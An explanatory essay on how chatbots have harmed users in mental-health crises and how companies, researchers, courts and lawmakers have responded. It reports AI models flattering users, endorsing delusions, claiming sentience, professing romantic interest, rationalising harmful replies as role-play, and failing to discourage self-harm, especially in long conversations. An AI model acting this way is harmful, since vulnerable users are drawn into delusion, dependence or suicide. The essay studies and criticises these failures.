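OpenAI introduced parental controls in late September 2025. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, restrict some features, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. According to the complaint filed by Adam Raine's parents, hundreds of messages were flagged in his case without leading to such an alert. The controls only work if a parent knows that the teenager uses ChatGPT and gets them to accept the link. Sewell Setzer's parents thought of Character.AI as a kind of game, and parents in that position would have little reason to set up controls.

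Age prediction, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026, depends less on parents. Software estimates whether someone is under 18 based on how they use their account. If it classifies them as under 18, ChatGPT applies its stricter rules for teenagers. This can protect a fifteen-year-old who gave a false birth date, but it will also misjudge some users' ages.

The evidence on how well protections for teenagers work is discouraging. Chakarian reported in 2026 that ChatGPT's suicide safeguards for teenagers had failed to alert parents. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media and technology for children, judged ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk. The group had tested the chatbot extensively and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The rating covers the whole product and doesn't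 measure how often a teenager would encounter a failure.

### Safety summaries

Until 2026, ChatGPT's safeguards had trouble with warning signs spread over several conversations. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT on Monday that he sees no reason to go on living, and on Thursday he opens a new chat and asks how to find a good home for his dog. Together, the two messages suggest that he may be planning suicide, but a model given only Thursday's chat will treat the question as routine and suggest shelters.

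In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced safety summaries, which are meant to connect the two chats. They work in roughly this way:

1. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about a serious warning sign in a conversation.
2. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, separately from the memory that ChatGPT uses to personalise its replies.
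3. If the note is relevant to a serious safety concern in a later conversation, ChatGPT receives it as context.
4. ChatGPT has been trained to respond more cautiously in light of the note, for example by calming the user, withholding details or suggesting something safer.

Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to write a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long to take the summary into account. The summaries affect only what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI's announcement does not describe them as a way to alert a relative or staff member.

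OpenAI tested the updates on simulated high-risk conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. Within a single long conversation, they improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others.

These gains are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. An improvement of 39 percent could mean a rise from 20 percent safe responses to about 28 percent, or from 70 percent to about 97 percent. The starting rate does have an upper limit, since no model can respond safely more than 100 percent of the time. If *s* is the starting rate, then

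1.39 × *s* ≤ 100%, so *s* ≤ 72%

A year after Adam Raine's death, before the improvement, the model failed to give the intended safe response in at least 28 percent of these tests. That minimum assumes OpenAI meant a relative improvement of 39 percent. If it meant 39 percentage points, the model failed in at least 39 percent. The tests were deliberately hard, and failures in ordinary use would be much rarer.

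In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could do some harm, for instance by leading ChatGPT to treat a novelist as suicidal because of something a character said. Deleting notes after a while limits that risk but also the protection they give. The lost protection would matter little for someone like Adam, whose messages would have produced new notes every week, and more for someone with two crises a year apart.

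In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses written with and without the summaries. A company that chose updates only by ratings and return visits would have had no reason to release this one. OpenAI did release it, which is a change from how it chose HH.

The safety summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI wrote that it might try similar methods for risks in biology and cybersecurity, but it did not mention delusions or emotional reliance. Allan Brooks threatened nobody, so a safety summary would probably not have carried any warning into his next chat, even though ChatGPT's ordinary memory could have brought his theory into it.

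Suicide is a practical risk to start with because a model can record a fact such as "The user said he intends to die." To write a useful note about Brooks, ChatGPT would have had to judge that his discovery was a delusion, and at the time it was assuring him that it wasn't. A note about dependence would be harder still, because the model would have to distinguish a user who has dropped their friends from one who merely chats every evening.

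### Old conversations replayed to new models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models would behave better in conversations that had already gone wrong. They used chat logs from people harmed by chatbots, which the Stanford-led team had studied earlier. From the logs of 18 of these users, they selected 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, in which the original chatbot clearly showed at least one of 16 behaviours. Eight researchers checked the selections by hand.

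For each user message, the model being tested received the conversation up to that point and wrote one reply. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then scored the reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question, and a score above a set threshold counted as a match. The researchers then replaced the new reply with the original chatbot's before moving on to the user's next message, so every model faced exactly the same conversations.

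The table shows how often several models displayed four of the 16 behaviours. The percentages in each column come from conversations selected for that behaviour, so they are far higher than they would be in everyday use.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 90.8% | 28.0% |
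| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |

OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which was released in March 2026. Moore and colleagues group four behaviours into a "delusional" category, which appeared in 50.3 percent of GPT-4o's replies and 15.6 percent of GPT-5.4's. The 15.6 percent figure overstates the remaining problem, because much of it comes from replies that took up metaphysical themes. GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in about one reply in 80. It was also more than twice as likely as GPT-4o to discourage self-harm.

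GPT-5.4 improved less on the behaviours that encourage attachment, and still expressed romantic interest in about a fifth of its replies in the relevant conversations. When a user told it something like "I originally told you I would make you feel things", it replied that this might be the most important thing anyone had said to it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini replied to the same message that it had no feelings in the human sense.

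The results also suggest that GPT-4o was a regression. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from April 2024, showed the delusional behaviours in 32.3 percent of its replies, about 18 percentage points less than GPT-4o. If OpenAI had run a test like this one in 2024, it might have noticed the difference before hundreds of millions of people used GPT-4o. Restoring GPT-4 Turbo would have had a drawback, though, because it discouraged self-harm in only 16.6 percent of replies.

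Other companies' newer models were not always better than their predecessors. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite endorsed delusions in 61.9 percent of replies, compared with 47.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Whether users benefit from these repairs therefore depends on the company and on which of its models they use.

Role-play explains some of the remaining failures. Moore and colleagues could read the reasoning that Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote before its replies. In that reasoning, Qwen often justified a harmful answer by treating the conversation as fiction. In one case, a user had said she wanted to travel the world with it in real life. Qwen reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but could be alive within the narrative, and then told her that making this journey with her was the mission it was born for.

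### The effect of 350 earlier messages

The main test shows each model at most 20 messages, but some of the original conversations ran to hundreds. Moore and colleagues therefore retested GPT-5.4 on the same stretches with more of the preceding conversation included. The share of its replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 percent with no extra messages to 41.1 percent with 350 earlier messages added.

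A long conversation with a compliant chatbot also contains more bad replies for the model to imitate. To separate this influence from length itself, the researchers fitted the following equation for each category of behaviour:

chance of the behaviour = *a* + *b* × (*N* ÷ 100) + *c* × (*P* ÷ 0.1)

*N* is the number of added messages, and *P* is the share of the chatbot's earlier messages that already showed the behaviour, so *b* is the effect of 100 more messages when that share stays the same. Moore and colleagues report that, after this adjustment, each extra 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviour, such as declarations of love, by about 6. Each extra 100 messages also made the model about 4 points less likely to discourage harm. Sycophancy did not change measurably.

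This result can be consistent with OpenAI's claim of more than 95 percent reliability in long conversations because the two tests measured different things. In OpenAI's test, users asked for instructions, and a model could pass by withholding them. GPT-5.4 also did well by that standard in DelusionEval's main test, where none of its replies helped with self-harm. But Moore and colleagues also counted whether it tried to dissuade the user, and the extra messages made a difference on that measure. For someone who has confided only in a chatbot, a reply that neither helps with self-harm nor discourages it may still be a serious failure.

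The increase from 30.0 to 41.1 percent is uncertain because the self-harm conversations came from only six people, and one or two of them could account for much of the gap. The two percentages also come from slightly different sets of conversations, since only users whose conversations were long enough could contribute to the second.

DelusionEval could also exaggerate the danger of new models. Each one had to continue a conversation that an older chatbot had already led astray, and a model that had answered the first strange message sensibly might never have reached that point. But the test may instead understate what people encountered, because it leaves out ChatGPT's memory and standing instructions, which the original users had. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again, it showed delusional behaviour in 50.3 percent of replies, compared with 86.2 percent for the original chatbots, most of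 which ran GPT-4o. A fall was expected because the researchers had picked passages where the original replies were especially bad, but the missing memory and instructions may also have contributed.

The scoring is also uncertain. GPT-5.1, the judge, agreed with the majority of human raters about 80 percent of the time, and nobody has ruled out that it was lenient towards other OpenAI models. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work. However, OpenAI's much better result does not depend on the judge alone, because a separate test with simulated users also supports it.

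### Simulated users and other companies' repairs

That test is Transluce's August 2026 evaluation, in which the same 157 simulated users talked to models released between May 2024 and July 2026. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82 percent of conversations. The newest models did so in about 2 to 36 percent, and they almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The two tests agree, which is strong evidence that the improvement is real, because Transluce defined its 14 behaviours with more than 30 clinical experts and used different conversations from those of Moore and colleagues.

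OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike. Both companies and Google also gave it special access to their systems, which it used to compare the consumer apps with the versions sold to developers, the ones most researchers test. The apps showed banners with sources of help but were otherwise not generally safer.

Many of the remaining failures occurred when a user presented a crisis as a practical task. Newer models still helped with a story about suicide when details suggested that it was about the user, and a few helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appeared in the same response, such as when a model urged someone to seek support and then wrote what they had asked for. Older models were more likely to write it without expressing any concern. A test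 that only checked whether the model had mentioned a hotline would miss the harm in these mixed responses. Adam Raine's parents made a similar complaint about ChatGPT.

Anthropic told Axios that it protects users through expert-informed training and through classifiers that detect a crisis and offer support during the conversation. Google described its measures only in general terms, as an extension of its long-standing work directing people to crisis support. Character.AI took the most drastic step by ending open-ended chat for minors, which may have prevented more harm to them than any change to its model could have.

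Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that there would always be failures. She thought the solution was to anticipate them rather than create a perfect model. Her view is close to the engineering claim, except that she wants researchers to use simulations to find faults before users do.

### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Several other tests have found that models often recognise distress but don't do enough about it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested six models in 4,200 simulated conversations, in matched pairs where the user was distressed in both but delusional in only one. The models detected the distress equally well in both cases, but differed in whether they acted on it. The researchers suggest that each false premise a model lets pass adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder to object later. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the statistical finding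 that a chatbot's own earlier messages help to keep a delusion going.

404 Media reported on a study of simulated delusional users in which the safer models, the newest GPT model and Claude, became more cautious as the conversation went on. Grok and Gemini performed worst. So the decline in caution during long conversations that Moore and colleagues found in GPT-5.4 may not be inevitable, and developers might be able to train a model to become more cautious when a conversation is long and strange.

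Chatbots still have difficulty with subtle signs of risk. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) described a test by the company Mpathic, in which 50 clinicians designed 300 role-plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The six models generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases. Mpathic also tested them on eating disorders, which users may present as dieting or discipline.

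*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed recent test of crisis responses. Clinicians wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and listed what a good reply to each should contain, with each item weighted by importance. The median of 25 models satisfied 71.4 percent of the weighted items and the best satisfied 88.4 percent, while clinician-revised reference answers satisfied 98.7 percent.

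The median scores were 98.2 percent for avoiding moralising and 94.5 percent for avoiding harmful content, but only 46.0 percent for calming the situation. When a model met every requirement for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one recommended step towards help 35.3 percent of the time. In most of those conversations the model pointed the user to some human help, but in about one in 18 it offered none. The best model reached 74.6 percent on calming the situation, so other companies could probably raise their scores without waiting for new technology.

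OpenAI has also widened its own testing. In September, its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented an open test, developed with more than 80 mental health experts, that covers everyday stress and relationships as well as emergencies. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety documentation for an October update to two GPT-6 models, includes this test and another in which simulated users try to draw out bad responses about mental health.

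Few of these tests last long enough to imitate months of use. Almost all of DistressBench's longer conversations have just three messages from the user, and even at that length models scored lower than they did on single messages (68.5 against 74.2 percent). Rein and colleagues therefore added 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, ten on encouraging emotional dependency and ten on reinforcing psychosis. In these, people tried to make one of Google's smaller models misbehave, and they succeeded in 18.

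## Lawsuits, news reports and the absence of compulsory incident reporting

Many of the tests that now catch these faults did not exist in March 2025, when OpenAI's warning came in enthusiastic emails from users who felt uniquely understood by ChatGPT. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails "got it on our radar" as a new kind of behaviour. But OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so it couldn't tell whether a few dozen people or a few hundred thousand were having such conversations.

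Journalists were reporting cases by early summer. On 13 June, the New York Times described Eugene Torres, an accountant whom ChatGPT had convinced that he was living in a simulated reality. By November, its reporters had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

### What OpenAI's staff already knew

These harms came to light partly from inside OpenAI. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's language model. Steven Adler, who then worked on safety at OpenAI and later studied Allan Brooks's transcript, recalled users writing on forums that they needed their Replika companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found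 that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

In memos and on Slack, some OpenAI employees argued that it was risky to let Replika use the model, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. The ban covered sexual content, which is easy to write a rule about, but not users' dependence on chatbots. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

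A researcher warned of the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and the Bing chatbot's threats and declarations of love in 2023 led OpenAI's staff to discuss how a misaligned model might manipulate people. In 2024, outside testers of ChatGPT's new voice mode told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when their work ended. The voice mode prompted OpenAI's first study of how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being, which it ran with MIT.

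OpenAI was investigating emotional attachment before anyone sued it. But it started about four years after the Replika debate, and it looked mainly at voice users, whereas Brooks and Adam Raine typed. By June 2025, it was also working on delusions and crises. That month Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, gave a talk to colleagues about protecting vulnerable users, and some colleagues told him afterwards about difficult experiences in their own families.

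The company therefore had general warnings for years and specific ones from March 2025. It lacked a record of individual cases, and outsiders supplied most of the cases that are now public. Some of the people harmed had tried to tell OpenAI themselves. Brooks wrote to its support staff, and Paul Hebert alleges that he wrote four times. Étienne Brisson, a Canadian whose relative had become delusional while using ChatGPT, started the Human Line Project in 2025 to support such people and collect their accounts. His volunteers in effect kept a register of cases, and some of the chat logs they gathered went to Moore and colleagues at Stanford.

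Neither the volunteers nor the reporters could work out how common the harm was. OpenAI later estimated that 560,000 users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT had harmed one in a hundred of them, that would be 5,600 people, and the Times would have found fewer than 1 percent of the cases. Altman wrote that "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states" could have serious problems. Mental health professionals told the Times that this might understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 percent of people are prone to delusional thinking. But being prone to delusions is very different from having one, and neither Altman nor his critics had a count of the people ChatGPT had made ill.

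### Forty-two attorneys general and a wave of suits

After the Raines' suit, seven more were filed against OpenAI on 6 November 2025, six on behalf of adults and one on behalf of a seventeen-year-old. Four of the seven people had died by suicide. Brooks was one of the plaintiffs. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative".

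In December, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, wrote to 13 AI companies about sycophantic and delusional replies. They asked the companies to test for such replies before release and to let independent auditors publish their findings without the company's approval. They also asked them to publish timelines for detecting and responding to harmful replies, and to notify the users who had received them. Such a notice would have helped Brooks in May 2025 if OpenAI had known which users to notify. The letter was not legally binding, but the states could sue.

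The lawyers in the November suits had asked California's courts to handle the cases together. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The bank represents the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after sharing his delusions with ChatGPT. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), signed on 3 February, brought twelve cases from four counties into a single proceeding, JCCP 5431. It paused all twelve and barred motions about evidence until a new judge took charge. The Raines had sued first and may have had the most to lose from waiting for the others.

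Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding. In early August, almost a year after the Raines sued, he approved the team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned them to avoid "undue disagreement or delay". By December the number of cases had grown from 12 to 33.

A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The San Francisco Focal reports that OpenAI argues it is a service. The strict rules on defective products would then not apply, and the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence. The same dispute arose in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, where a Florida court let her sue over the chatbot's design as a product, but a California judge doesn't have to follow that ruling.

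In a related federal case, Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 to dismiss a suit on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Adams, and then himself. OpenAI had objected that the family was already suing in state court over the same deaths, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling lets the federal suit proceed alongside the state one but does not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

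On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while knowing it was dangerous, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. It relies on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on public nuisance law. On the deception claim, the state can focus on whether what OpenAI told consumers was true, so it has less need than the Raines to prove what caused a particular death. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, according to PBS NewsHour's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

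The two sides spent the summer disputing which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court because the complaint mentions a federal law on children's privacy (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In September the judge sent it back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Later that month Florida asked for a temporary injunction (Perry, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026).

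Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the eight complaints share the same lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one investigation than to eight. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. They also treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways of manipulating users into dependence. OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

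### What a court can find out

Courts can compel a company to hand over evidence, which no reporter or volunteer can do. In a process called discovery, each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the plaintiffs in California will ask for OpenAI's internal safety evaluations, its messages about product plans, and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Such documents could show when OpenAI learned that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, and whether its software flagged Adam Raine's messages while he was alive or only when his family's lawyers ran them through it later.

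Sworn testimony may matter most where the two sides disagree about who decided what. Families of mass shooting victims in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended reporting the attacker's account to the authorities, and that officials responsible for public relations overruled it. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). That case is about violence towards others, but the Raines also need to know what happened inside OpenAI after its software flagged a risk.

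Courts can also obtain conversations in large numbers. In January 2026, a federal judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to the news organisations suing it over copyright. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents the Raines, discusses the order in its guide to AI lawsuits. The order covers 80 times as many conversations as each research group received in Anthropic's pilot. If severe potential to distort a user's beliefs is as common on ChatGPT as Sharma and colleagues found it to be on Claude, about 15,000 of the 20 million conversations would show it. But the publishers' lawyers have the conversations to look for copied articles, and psychiatrists can't use them to study delusions.

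Lawsuits are a slow way to detect harm. Sewell Setzer's mother sued almost eight months after he died, and Adam Raine's parents sued four and a half months after his death. Charbel Habib's fifteen-year-old son, Mathias, died by suicide in April 2026. The family waited three months for information while Lebanese police investigated the boy's devices, and sued OpenAI in October. They allege that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. If so, this happened well after the release of GPT-5 and the October 2025 update, and engineers relying on the lawsuit would have learned of it six months after Mathias's death.

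Lawsuits also select for the worst cases. A family usually needs to find the conversations, connect them with the harm, and persuade a lawyer that the damages will justify the cost. A death can meet those conditions, but a woman who has gradually stopped seeing her friends may not think she has been harmed, and if she lives alone, nobody else may notice. Engineers who learned about chatbots only from court filings would hear a lot about suicide, very little about dependence, and nothing about people whom a chatbot had talked out of suicide.

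A new lawsuit does not necessarily add new evidence. Florida's complaint describes Brooks, Torres and several people who died, but it takes their stories from newspapers, magazines and earlier lawsuits, and sometimes distorts them. For example, it alleges that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of their communications, but that figure is Adler's and covers only one of their conversations.

The same complaint describes sycophancy as a "feature" that OpenAI rolled out in 2025 and designed to draw people into deeper conversations. The evidence on HH, the update that flattered users, points instead to a mistake in training. Engineers need to know which account is right to prevent another update like HH, though a lawyer can win a case without settling the question.

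Many lawsuits end before the public learns what discovery revealed. Garcia's case against Character.AI ended in a settlement with undisclosed terms, and OpenAI gave Adam Raine's transcripts to the court under seal. Families may have good reasons to settle, such as privacy or the strain of a trial. But other chatbot companies, like airlines, can learn from an accident only if someone publishes its cause.

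The threat of a lawsuit may also affect what a company chooses to find out. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* suggests that well-documented safety testing will put a company in a better position in court. That is plausible when the company fixed the faults its tests found. But if it releases a model without fixing a known fault, the test result becomes evidence that it knew about the fault, so a cautious executive might prefer not to run the test.

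Even so, the suits put pressure on companies. OpenAI's admission about long conversations and Character.AI's first new safety measures each came within a day of a suit, so the suits seem to have influenced at least the timing of these announcements.

### How aviation learns from accidents

Aviation became safe partly because the law makes airlines report what goes wrong, though people who compare AI with aircraft usually have the engineering in mind. In the United States, an aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of any accident, which includes any death or serious injury connected with the flight between boarding and disembarking. The same duty covers some incidents in which nobody is hurt, such as a flight control failure.

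The NTSB is independent of both the airlines and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its investigators examine the wreckage, interview witnesses and recover the aircraft's two recorders. One recorder stores at least the last 25 hours of measurements such as altitude, speed and the position of the controls, and the other stores cockpit sound. The investigators then publish a report that gives the probable cause and recommends changes. They can address these recommendations to anyone, including the FAA.

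Aviation also separates investigating accidents from assigning blame. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents. Bereaved families can still sue the airline for damages, but US law bars them from using the NTSB's report on the accident as evidence. OpenAI has no comparable forum for discussing Adam Raine's conversations and has described them mainly in a legal defence, where admitting a fault could be expensive.

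Near misses are worth reporting too. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost done the same thing for the same reason. United warned its own pilots but had no system for telling other airlines. In 1976, the FAA and NASA set up a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes names from the reports and shares the findings, and the FAA usually doesn't penalize pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes.

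Brooks's complaint to OpenAI resembled United's near miss because he had recovered and could describe in detail what had gone wrong. OpenAI's Trust and Safety team should have seen his report, and so should Google and Anthropic, since the Times later found that their chatbots continued his delusion in much the same way.

When a chatbot slowly harms someone, the outcome can be as easy to miss as the process. Aircraft faults can also develop slowly, but engineers knew that the Comet, the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers, had a problem because two of them broke up in the air and fell into the sea in 1954. They put another Comet's fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure inside, as happens on every flight, until the metal tore. They concluded that tiny cracks had grown with each flight. Moore and colleagues did something comparable when they gave GPT-5.4 hundreds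 of earlier messages to see whether its behaviour would get worse.

Reporting an accident does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and within a month investigators had published evidence that an automatic system had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Regulators let other 737 MAXs keep flying until a second crash in March 2019 brought the death toll to 346. According to the Raines, OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of their son's messages, also with little effect.

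Chatbot companies already have the equivalent of a flight recorder because they store whole conversations. The main things missing are a duty to report serious harm and independent investigators with the right to read those conversations. Since 2021, the United States has required the kind of reporting that OpenAI's Adrien Ecoffet described from companies that make or operate self-driving cars, which must report crashes to the federal road safety agency.

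An airline always knows when one of its aircraft has crashed, but a chatbot company cannot report a death it hasn't heard about.

### How regulators watch medicines

Drug companies have a problem more like OpenAI's, because the harm a medicine does can look like ordinary illness and may take months to appear. In the United States, a company that learns of a serious side effect not described on the drug's label must report it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days, whether or not it thinks the drug was responsible. Doctors and patients can also report side effects, and the FDA publishes the reports in a database and looks for patterns.

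This system misses most cases. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies for a 2006 article in the journal *Drug Safety* and found that a median of 94 percent of adverse reactions went unreported. The database also doesn't record how many people took a drug without trouble, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. Its main use is in choosing what to study next.

In 2004, the FDA investigated whether antidepressants made some young people suicidal. Individual reports couldn't settle this, because depressed teenagers are at higher risk of suicide with or without medication. So the agency pooled 24 randomised trials with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4 percent of those on an antidepressant showed suicidal thinking or behaviour, compared with 2 percent of those on a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. The FDA ordered its strongest warning, and researchers have argued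 since about whether the warning did harm by discouraging treatment.

It is similarly uncertain whether Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer would have become suicidal without a chatbot. Regulators cannot pool chatbot trials in this way because there are hardly any. The closest example is a trial by Fang and colleagues, but it lasted only four weeks and had no comparison group without a chatbot.

Long trials have exposed slow harms that reports alone did not settle. The maker of the painkiller Vioxx withdrew it in 2004, after more than five years on the market, after a trial showed that patients who took it for over 18 months had more heart attacks and strokes than those on a placebo. An earlier trial had suggested the danger, but the company explained the result differently. Even with compulsory reports and an expert regulator, a slow harm can take years to establish when the illness it causes is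 common.

If chatbot companies had to follow the 15-day rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the messages Brooks sent to its support staff, and also Hebert's if his account is accurate. The March emails to Altman might not have counted, since the people who wrote them were delighted. Adam Raine's case would have qualified before August only if the rule required companies to report flags like those on his messages.

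A rule that broad would need a high threshold. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, while the FDA receives roughly two million reports a year about all medicines. A company could instead report every death or hospital admission it hears about, along with the total number of users whose messages its software has flagged several weeks in a row.

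### The first reporting rules for chatbots

California passed the best-known chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The law clearly covers Character.AI, and it probably covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT when people use it as Adam Raine did. But it exempts some chatbots built only for purposes such as customer service, and courts may have to decide which chatbots are covered.

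The duty to report starts later. As enacted, the law requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. Each report must include a description of the operator's procedures and the number of times the operator referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. Reports must leave out anything that could identify a user, and the office will publish the data.

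| | US aviation | US medicines | Companion chatbots in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company reports | Accidents and some serious incidents | Serious, unexpected side effects | Number of crisis referrals, and its procedures |
| When | Immediately | Within 15 days of learning of the case | Once a year, from July 2027 |
| Who examines individual cases | NTSB | The company and the FDA | Nobody under this law |

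The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in distress, because the software has become better at detecting distress, or because the chatbot has started giving out hotline numbers too readily. In Adam Raine's case, OpenAI counts more than 100 occasions when ChatGPT directed him to seek help. If SB 243 had been in force, those could have been reported as more than 100 successful referrals, and the state would have received the figure in July 2026, fifteen months after he died.

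SB 243 also lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation if they are injured because an operator breaks the law. That should give companies a reason to comply, but it also relies more on lawsuits to detect harm. A New York law in force since November 2025 similarly requires companion chatbots to respond to suicidal users and remind people that they are not talking to a human, but it does not require companies to report incidents.

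California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the legislature wrote the law with disasters in mind, such as a model that escapes its developers' control or an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. If more than 50 people killed themselves after each talking to the same chatbot, their deaths probably wouldn't qualify, because they would not be a single incident.

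The European Union has come closest to a general duty to report incidents. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, including deaths and serious harm to health that a model causes directly or indirectly. Under a code of practice that OpenAI has signed, companies have 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. The reports do not have to be public.

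Under that European code, the reporting deadline runs from when a company finds, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved in causing the harm. Unlike the American rule on medicines, the code leaves this judgment to the company. OpenAI told a California court that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death. A company that took the same view of a death in Europe might conclude that it had nothing to report.

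Otherwise, the public depends on what companies choose to disclose. No law required OpenAI to publish its estimates of users in distress, as it did in October 2025, and it can stop doing so at any time. That month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" because the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.
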